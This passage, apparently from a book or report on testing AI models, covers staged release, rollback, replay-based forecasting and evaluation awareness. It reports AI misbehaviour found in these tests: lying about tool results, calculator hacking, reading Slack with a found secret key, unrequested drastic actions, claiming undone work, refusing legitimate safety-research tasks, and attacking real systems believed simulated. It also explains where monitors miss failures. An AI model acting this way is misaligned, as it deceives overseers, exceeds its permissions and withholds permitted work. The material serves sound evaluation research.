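The average can hide harm to a small group. If 0.5 per cent of chats are in Welsh, a sample of 4,700 contains about 24 of them, too few to reveal anything but a very large problem. The two groups being compared can also affect each other. Once fraudsters discover that one version is easier to fool, they may open new accounts until they get it, and an accountant who is busy with the weaker version's mistakes will have less time to check the other version's refunds. A randomised comparison also raises the question of consent, because it is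 an experiment on customers who may not know they are in one.

### Rollback

A canary release limits the damage only if the shop can quickly return to the previous version, which is called rollback. Engineers decide in advance what will trigger a rollback (say, a single refund above the agent's limit). If that happens, they direct all chats back to the previous version. They can run a drill to find out how long this takes, as with an emergency shutdown.

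Rollback can also help show what caused a problem. If harmful replies stop when the old version returns, the new version probably caused them. If they continue, the engineers should look at what both versions share, such as the customer database.

Going back to the old software does not undo what the new software did, such as paying refunds or sending messages to customers. Anything the new version saved to an agent's memory also remains. If a fraudster got it to save a note saying that a certain customer is always entitled to a refund, the old version may act on that note. The shop would also have to restore the memory from a backup, losing every genuine note saved since. If the shop gets its model from a supplier, it can return to the previous one only if the supplier still offers it.

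### Staff use and restricted release

Frontier laboratories also widen access in steps, but they usually choose the first users based on who they are and how much the laboratory trusts them, rather than at random. A restricted release, like use by staff, is small-scale production use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, describes the process. Anthropic had let staff use new snapshots of earlier models as soon as evaluations during training suggested that they were ready. This time it was worried about damage to its own systems, so it added a 24-hour review. Only a small testing group had access, and Anthropic kept the model out of internal agent tools such as its programming assistant, Claude Code.

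During those 24 hours, specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time. In one, security staff tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. In another, the team ran the model on a week of real coding prompts from staff. Research leaders reviewed the combined findings and lifted the block, and staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, on terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work.

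Anthropic later found that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use by staff. Anthropic says this happened because the behaviour was rare and the AI system that ran its automated tests had trouble faking very long working sessions. Limiting access to a few people also made it harder to cover the variety of work that the whole staff would bring.

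That conflict affects every form of staged access, because a smaller group of users limits both the damage and the evidence. Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs during staff use. Even at one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one attempt. A few testers will not produce that many outputs from varied, realistic sessions in a day.

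Staff use revealed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response. Small-scale use by outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. But rare failures have fewer chances to occur in small-scale use, and partners can report only what they notice, whereas Anthropic automatically monitored its own staff's sessions. The lack of reports therefore doesn't show that the model behaved better for partners.

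Restricted release can also give developers time to prepare safeguards for a wider audience. Anthropic planned to use its findings on Mythos Preview to inform later releases. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of how capable the model was.

OpenAI now requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before each expansion of access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November 2026 policy, employees first use a model in an isolated research environment. After a review, they use it through ordinary tools, such as the staff version of ChatGPT, and the company considers how it behaves on their real work when deciding on release. By then the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a major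 change in risk.

Before that step, OpenAI tests whether the model tends to bypass security restrictions and whether staff can monitor it. It also turns on the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, configured as they will be for the public, so staff who use the model also test the filters. Employees who use its coding assistant, Codex, must normally turn on a feature that evaluates risky actions and refers them back to the user. These precautions lower the risk, but some failures will then appear only as blocked attempts.

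Before a public release, the company runs further evaluations and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Its staff also review the alerts from internal use to check whether the model's behaviour has changed. 日本時事新聞 reports that after release, investigators can combine evidence from several accounts. This is an advantage of production, because a criminal who splits an attack into 20 innocent-looking requests from 20 accounts may get past any test that examines one conversation at a time. OpenAI still limits some advanced abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to vetted users.

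Testing on the production system depends on someone noticing the failures. OpenAI monitors its staff's sessions in several layers, from probes of the model's internal activity, through an AI reviewer and an investigating agent, to human responders (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The company also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Without such tests, a month of staff use with no detected failures could mean that the model behaved well or that the monitors missed its failures.

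OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests to measure known risks, and monitoring during training and deployment to understand behaviour more broadly. Staff use adds to that understanding only for the ways staff tend to use the system. Employees of an AI company write a lot of code and can easily report a strange reply to the right person, but few of them are young teenagers, in a mental health crisis, or trying to get a refund for something they never bought.

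## The case for replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI's staff can't stand in for its customers, but the company has records of what those customers typed, and the online shop has similar logs. Before release, engineers can give these old messages to a new agent and read its replies without sending them to customers.

People who favour replay agree with the advocates of live testing that invented test cases are a poor guide to real use, and with the security specialists that an untested model shouldn't be answering real people. Replay resembles shadow mode, except that the conversations are already over, so engineers need no connection to the live service and can run the same 50,000 chats through every candidate model.

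Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which calls its version deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened in production. OpenAI is evaluating its own method here, but the paper also includes the forecasts that went badly.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

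The method works like this:

1. Engineers take recent conversations with the current model and pick user messages from them at random. Ordinary requests therefore turn up about as often as they do in real use.
2. Software strips out account details and other identifying information.
3. For each chosen message, the engineers keep the conversation up to that point and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
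4. The candidate model writes a new reply to the same message, in conditions as close to production as the engineers can manage.
5. An automated audit looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the team adds any important ones to its list.
6. For every behaviour on the list, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) decides whether each reply shows it. The proportion that does is the forecast.
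7. After release, the same graders mark a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

If the shop replays 50,000 chats and finds 20 replies that reveal another customer's address, it forecasts 40 such replies per 100,000 chats. A canary release of the same size might have uncovered the same fault, but only by showing real customers someone else's address about 20 times.

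Most safety tests don't make predictions that can be checked after release. OpenAI's established test for forbidden content uses what the company calls Challenging Prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. Users mostly send easier messages, so a 6 per cent failure rate on these prompts would not predict the rate in production, and data collected after release could not show it to be wrong.

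### Forecasting GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or the encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

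For the earlier releases, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. GPT-5.4 was a stricter test because they registered its forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed a second set, which the main analysis uses. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the second set was blind, even though it was made after release.

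To judge a forecast, the researchers divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

error = max(forecast ÷ actual, actual ÷ forecast)

If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. A perfect forecast scores 1. Error is measured as a ratio because the behaviours differ so much in frequency. A forecast that is off by 10 in 100,000 is nearly right for a behaviour that occurs 300 times, but badly wrong for one that occurs twice.

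By this measure the typical forecast was quite good. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5 times across the releases, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which is less impressive than it looks because some of these behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others, and anyone who knew which ones were common would score well.

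The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
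| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

### Comparison with simpler methods

When a company decides whether to release a model, it first wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and the Challenging Prompts predicted this for forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in seven. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

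Three of the six large changes that the Challenging Prompts missed were in extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test could not show any difference between them. In production, the rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 in 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a smaller rise, to 1.3 in 100,000, which would be two or three cases in a sample of 200,000 conversations.

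The researchers also converted the Challenging Prompts scores into predicted rates by fitting earlier models' scores to their production rates. The simulation was more accurate than these predictions for six of nine kinds of content. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the team does not consider it confirmed because they had corrected a mistake in the comparison method after seeing the outcomes.

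Assuming no change was harder to beat. For this comparison the researchers had registered a different score, the negative log-likelihood:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of cases the graders found among N real replies. The score measures how surprising the outcome would have been if the forecast were right, so lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the claim that it was more accurate overall (p-value = 0.66).

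Errors on common behaviours tend to weigh most in this score, so a single error can decide the result. The team miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts into its registration as 74 in 100,000, when the real figure was 267.7. With the wrong figure, the simulation appeared slightly ahead on average (though not significantly), and the correction put it slightly behind.

OpenAI emphasises the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For these, the simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in eight cases out of 11, but for the other behaviours it did so in only three out of nine. Emphasising the first group favours the simulation somewhat, because nobody knows before release which rates will change, and the assumption of no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for that group. Still, a method that always predicts no change can never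 give a warning. Lying about tools roughly tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the old messages differ from the ones the new model will get, or because the replay differs from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own production conversations. A perfect simulation would have matched the model's production rates apart from sampling noise, so any larger difference had to come from the replay.

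Most of the largest errors were of this kind. If the replay had matched production perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software that serves customers, and has since fixed the difference. It's encouraging that the worst errors came from engineering, because OpenAI can improve its software more easily than it can predict what people will type.

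OpenAI now tries to cancel out such errors by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model. If the replay halves every rate, the ratio between the two models is still right. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5. The exception was sexual content, which it predicted would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies. OpenAI counted a change as significant if a gap that large had less than a one-in-10 chance of arising by luck, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. Across ten categories, that threshold would produce about one false alarm on average.

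The same card reports that the replay itself introduced a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for dishonest and other misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much. This is a real weakness, because the method's main attraction is that people can check its forecasts, and they can do so only if the company keeps its measurements comparable between releases.

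### Calculator hacking

The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 introduced one that few people writing safety tests would have thought of. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that training rewards without doing the work the reward was meant to encourage.

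Williams and colleagues found that their automated audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have caught the behaviour before release. The old conversations did not need to contain examples of the behaviour, because it appeared in the new model's replies to ordinary requests. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT use across these releases.

A single success in hindsight is limited evidence, especially because calculator hacking was unusually common in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about three replies in 100,000. Their audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. That conclusion depends on their assumption that the audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

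The simulation's worst error, the 21-fold one in the table, was also on calculator hacking. Anyone relying on that forecast would have thought OpenAI had nearly got rid of the problem, when it had become about three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

### Can the model tell that it is a replay?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so the researchers measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to read each conversation and classify it as real use or a test. They also used monitors to search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it. Williams and colleagues got these rates for GPT-5.2:

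| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the separate copy misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

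The replayed conversations looked like real use largely because everything before the last reply was real. This is a considerable advantage over other methods of making tests realistic, which have to imitate how users write. But in this test, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

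### Agents and invented tool results

The forecasts above concern chat. Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and servers it worked with last month have since changed. If engineers connected the candidate to live systems instead, it could delete real files or leak real data, which are the harms they are trying to forecast.

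OpenAI's answer is to have another language model make up the tool results. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which the company's own employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, to simulate the same work with GPT-5.5. They gave the model that invented the results four kinds of help:

- It could see the original session, so that if the new agent ran the same command it got the same result, including any error.
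- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on that copy.
- It could look up how tools had responded in other sessions.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could find out what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulation had no extra help, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all four kinds. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

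The 49.5 per cent figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the fake, not the share of invented results that were correct. An invented result can be plausible and still be wrong, like an approval from the shop's fake payment service. The judge was also built on the same model that invented the results, so it may have missed errors that the model tends to make. The researchers tried to make the judge stronger by improving its instructions and the simulator's in turn over eight rounds.

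The judge mistook later simulations for real conversations less often. The rate was 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6 per cent for the next flagship model. By then the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, so the drop may reflect a more accurate judge rather than a less realistic simulation.

A better check is to compare how often simulated and real agents misbehave. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour were only just within the margin of error of the real rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more actions that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored how staff used the model, but it gave no figures for this comparison. Some of the replayed sessions also came from a late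 version of the same model, which made this test easier than forecasting the behaviour of a model that nobody had used yet.

The company ran 54,218 internal coding tasks with both the new model, Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking for permission.

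Awareness rates were higher in these tasks than in chat. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated sessions and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original traffic because several models had produced those sessions. It also found that Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on Astra recognising the simulation. However, that analysis could only exclude tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion.

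Engineers can also use replay to test safeguards. OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. Its new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones it missed to be minor.

### Can outsiders use the method?

Only OpenAI has access to its logs, so outsiders cannot use them to check the company's results. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish their anonymised chats.

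Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is surprisingly good for chats that are two or three years old, but it is weak evidence for a release decision.

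Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report much worse results for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. Errors for these were about 37 times those for the other behaviours, according to the paper. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6 times that it gives for all misaligned behaviours, so the two figures probably come from different calculations, and the size of the gap is uncertain. Larger errors for agent behaviours are unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two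 user messages, and 3 per cent were only a greeting.

Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for alignment tests, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. They got nearly the same ranking with another judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

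An outside group could run such a replay today on any model it can use. To do so before release, it would need early access from the developer. It would also need the developer's production figures to check its forecasts, and it would still have to trust those figures.

### What old conversations leave out

As in shadow mode, users can't respond to what the new model writes. OpenAI's method limits this problem by asking for only one reply, and in preliminary experiments the researchers gained little from simulating several turns. Their separation of errors is also reassuring: using GPT-5.4's own conversations, which include people's reactions to its earlier replies, instead of GPT-5.2's changed the forecasts by a factor of at most about 2.5. But both models were chatbots that people used in similar ways, and a model with a very different manner could change how users behave by much more.

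Old messages also can't contain requests for things the old system couldn't do. If the shop lets its new agent cancel subscriptions, last month's log may contain no requests to cancel one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about sudden jumps in what a model can do. Even without such a jump, the way people use a model changes over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although system prompt changes may explain part of this. The researchers now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts than the longer periods they sampled.

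Replay also misses very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages and presents the method as an addition to red teaming and targeted tests. A new attack on the refund agent will not appear in last month's chats, so replaying them will not reveal it.

The forecasts also depend on the graders, which need the chain of thought to recognise some kinds of deception. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. If that continues, a fall in the forecast rate of deception could mean that models have become more honest or that graders are missing more deception.

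Privacy restricts which conversations a company can replay. For its ChatGPT forecasts, OpenAI used only chats from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, chats from employees and business accounts, and everything that arrived through its API or its coding assistant. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with file attachments. The fraudster's conversation with the shop's refund agent would be left out both because the shop reaches its model through an API and because the instructions arrived in a PDF.

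The shop could replay its own chats, but it would first have to remove its customers' details, which can distort the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but the company suspects that removing identifying details caused false positives. A grader that sees a blank where a user typed a doctor's name, for example, might conclude that the model made the name up.

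## Does a model behave in a test as it does in use?

Replayed chats are hard to recognise as tests because they come from real use. Most safety tests have no real chats to replay. A company is unlikely to have logs of an agent secretly sabotaging its safety research, so testing for this means inventing the laboratory, the project and the colleagues giving instructions. A model that recognises the scenario as invented may behave differently from how it would in real use.

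Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. It is a particular problem for testing in isolated copies, because a copy is a good guide to production only if the model acts the same way in both. Awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. Suppose every customer in the online shop's staging system is called Test User. The refund agent might notice this, infer that it is being tested, and refuse a fraudulent claim that it would have paid in production. Or it might conclude that no money will move, and pay a claim it would otherwise have refused.

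Testers mostly detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading what it writes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. Such counts are minimums, because Anthropic found in its tests of Claude Mythos 5 that the model did not always put its awareness into words.

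### Separating the task from the environment

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants at a frontier laboratory. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also wanted to know whether the models could tell the tests from real work and, if so, which cues they used.

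A model's awareness that it is being tested can come from its environment or its task. Environment-driven awareness comes from cues such as a tool that returns implausible results or a user who doesn't write like a person. Task-driven awareness comes from the request itself. A model asked to help make other models less inclined to preserve themselves may suspect a test however convincing its environment is.

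Engineers can improve the environment, but task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, because companies don't yet give models many of the most dangerous tasks. Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still represent real use, because a model given the same tasks in real use will have the same suspicions there. That seems right for tasks that models already do, but it is an assumption for tasks that nobody has given them yet.

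The researchers used Anthropic's tool Petri, in which an evaluator model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the model under test tries to use. On its own, the evaluator sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The researchers therefore studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and built an imitation of its scaffold, the software that supplies a model's system prompt, tools and messages.

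For real material, they used their own institute's Claude Code sessions. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the researchers ran those tasks again inside the scaffold. This gave them three sets of sessions to compare:

| Sessions | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real | AISI staff's own work | Real |
| Rebuilt | The same work | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | AI research, with chances to sabotage it | Simulated |

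Real and rebuilt sessions involve the same work, so a model that can tell them apart must be detecting a difference in the environment. If it can't tell them apart but still recognises the sabotage tests, it is probably doing so from the task.

Souly and colleagues measured whether models were aware of being tested, both with and without asking them. For unprompted awareness, they had a language model search each session for any mention of testing, and people reviewed what it flagged. For prompted awareness, they either showed a model two sessions and asked which was more likely to be a test, or loaded one session as if the model had just done the work and asked whether it had been a test. Asking measures whether a model can recognise a test, which it may be able to do without mentioning it during its work.

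Three Claude models compared real and rebuilt sessions, and most did worse than chance at picking out the rebuilt one. The best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scaffold helped, since Sonnet 4.5 judged sessions from the original Petri more test-like than those from the new scaffold in 74 per cent of comparisons. But all three models could distinguish the sabotage tests from real work, and they often said this was because the situation was so sensitive.

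These results suggest that the researchers had largely stopped the environment from revealing the tests to these models, but that the task still revealed them. However, the comparison was fairly forgiving. AISI tests AI systems, so some of its staff's real work probably looked like a test too. Real sessions from a bank or a hospital might have been easier to tell from simulated ones.

Unprompted mentions of a possible test appeared in 12.7 per cent of cases for the early Opus 4.5, or 17.1 per cent when it could reason before answering. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. Opus did slightly better than Sonnet on some of the prompted comparisons, so its lower rate of mentioning tests does not mean it was worse at recognising them. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this result is not very informative.

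A model that mentions it might be in a test does not necessarily believe that it is. Models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task, and later reasoned as if everything were real.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few sessions, but human reviewers judged all the ones they checked to be false alarms. The team points out that a model might commit sabotage only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it. If so, it would behave best in tests it can recognise. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also refused many of the safety research tasks, which gave them fewer chances for sabotage.

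In one anecdote, the refusals seen in tests carried over to real use. A researcher asked Claude Code to help edit transcripts so that models under test would say they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation.

### Making the tests more convincing

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways to make Petri's tests harder to recognise as tests. In earlier work that they cite, models had rated Petri tests as less realistic than real conversations in 95 per cent of comparisons.

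The first of their techniques, critique refinement, has the model under test help to disguise the test:

1. The evaluator drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A separate copy of the model under test reads the draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
3. The evaluator rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy compares the two versions and picks the more realistic one.

In the main experiment, the evaluator started with four drafts and put each through two rounds of criticism. The four resulting drafts then competed in a knockout, and the model under test saw only the winner.

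The other technique, DISH, is for tests of coding agents. It runs the model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, so the system prompt and tool descriptions match those of the live product.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the model one complete test and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the model picks the test. The rate would be about 50 per cent if the model couldn't tell the two apart.

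| Model | Standard Petri | Critique refinement | Coding tests, standard Petri | Coding tests, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In the coding tests, using both techniques worked better than using either alone. But after critique refinement, Opus 4.8 still rated the real conversation as more realistic 93 per cent of the time, so it could easily recognise the tests when asked.

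These figures look much worse than AISI's, partly because the comparison is harder. AISI compared real and simulated versions of the same work. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared tests of misconduct with 20 real conversations from WildChat, so a model could tell them apart by their subject as well as their surroundings. (They also used a set of real coding sessions.) A low win rate therefore doesn't show how much of the problem better engineering could solve.

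Petri 2.0 already included a simpler remedy, a realism filter that screens out unrealistic actions by the evaluator. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared it with critique refinement. They think earlier remedies, including the filter, leave a substantial gap between tests and real use.

Revising messages to look natural takes computing time, and the more the evaluator revised them, the more the test tended to drift from its subject. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took the test's purpose into account only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. If the fraud disappears from a test of whether an agent will conceal fraud, the test becomes very realistic but no longer tests anything useful. The revisions still improved realism in the tests that stayed on their subject.

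The researchers also used a similar amount of computing to run longer tests, with 235 turns by the evaluator instead of 30, spread over several versions of the conversation. The longer tests found more misbehaviour than critique refinement but were less realistic. On Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic versions won only 18 per cent of comparisons, against 28 per cent for critique refinement on the same set of tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues think longer tests are better for finding misbehaviour in current models, which rarely seem to game a test. Realism matters more if developers start to suspect that a model is gaming its tests.

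### What a lower score means

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 out of 100 crude tests but only two out of 100 realistic ones. It is the same model in both, so the lower rate doesn't mean it has become safer. The crude tests may have provoked misbehaviour that would almost never occur in real use, in which case the higher rate was a false alarm. But the realistic tests may also have removed the opportunity to misbehave.

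Critique refinement lowered GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour and raised the scores of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ahlqvist and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why.

Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic actions nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It tended to take them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter, and no human it could reach. The realistic tests never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns within the organisation instead. The original score was probably too high as an estimate of everyday behaviour, but a company that does put an agent in that position would still want to know that the model tends to act drastically there.

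The original score made Sonnet 4.6 look safer than it was. In the crude tests, the harm was explicit and the model refused. In the realistic tests, the same harm was hidden in routine work for a plausible boss or introduced gradually, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with it, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't and skipped approval steps in long tasks. The crude tests were shorter and gave it less opportunity to do either.

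AISI's case study also suggests that pressure on an evaluator to find misalignment does not always inflate a score. Petri's evaluator normally had instructions to do this, and they sometimes led it to make innocent tasks look dubious. For example, it turned a project on improving a model's mathematics into one on solving pupils' homework for them instead of teaching them. Some models then refused to help. When Souly and colleagues removed this pressure, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the early Opus 4.5.

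If a score falls after testers make a test more realistic, they therefore need to check that the model still had a chance to misbehave. For a common fault, they can also compare the new score with the rate in production, as OpenAI does with its replay forecasts, but there may be no production cases of research sabotage to count.

### When a model takes the real world for a test

In 2026, Claude models under test attacked real outside systems after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. In their reasoning, the models often described the real internet as simulated. In July, Anthropic took this as evidence that they had believed it. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in a fuller assessment of the incidents that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

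The company's researchers investigated whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system. They showed each tool result from the original run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system, so the model was evidently able to recognise one. During the run itself, however, it had clearly identified such evidence as real only three times, or after about 1 per cent of its actions.

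Next, the researchers stopped the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. Soon after it committed to a harmful plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged the possibility. Fewer than 200 actions later, about 15 per cent did, although the evidence was no weaker. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read (27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent otherwise).

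To see whether any of this affected what the model did, Anthropic's researchers returned to chosen moments in the session, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there. When they added signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to the harmful plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of reruns, with or without these signs.

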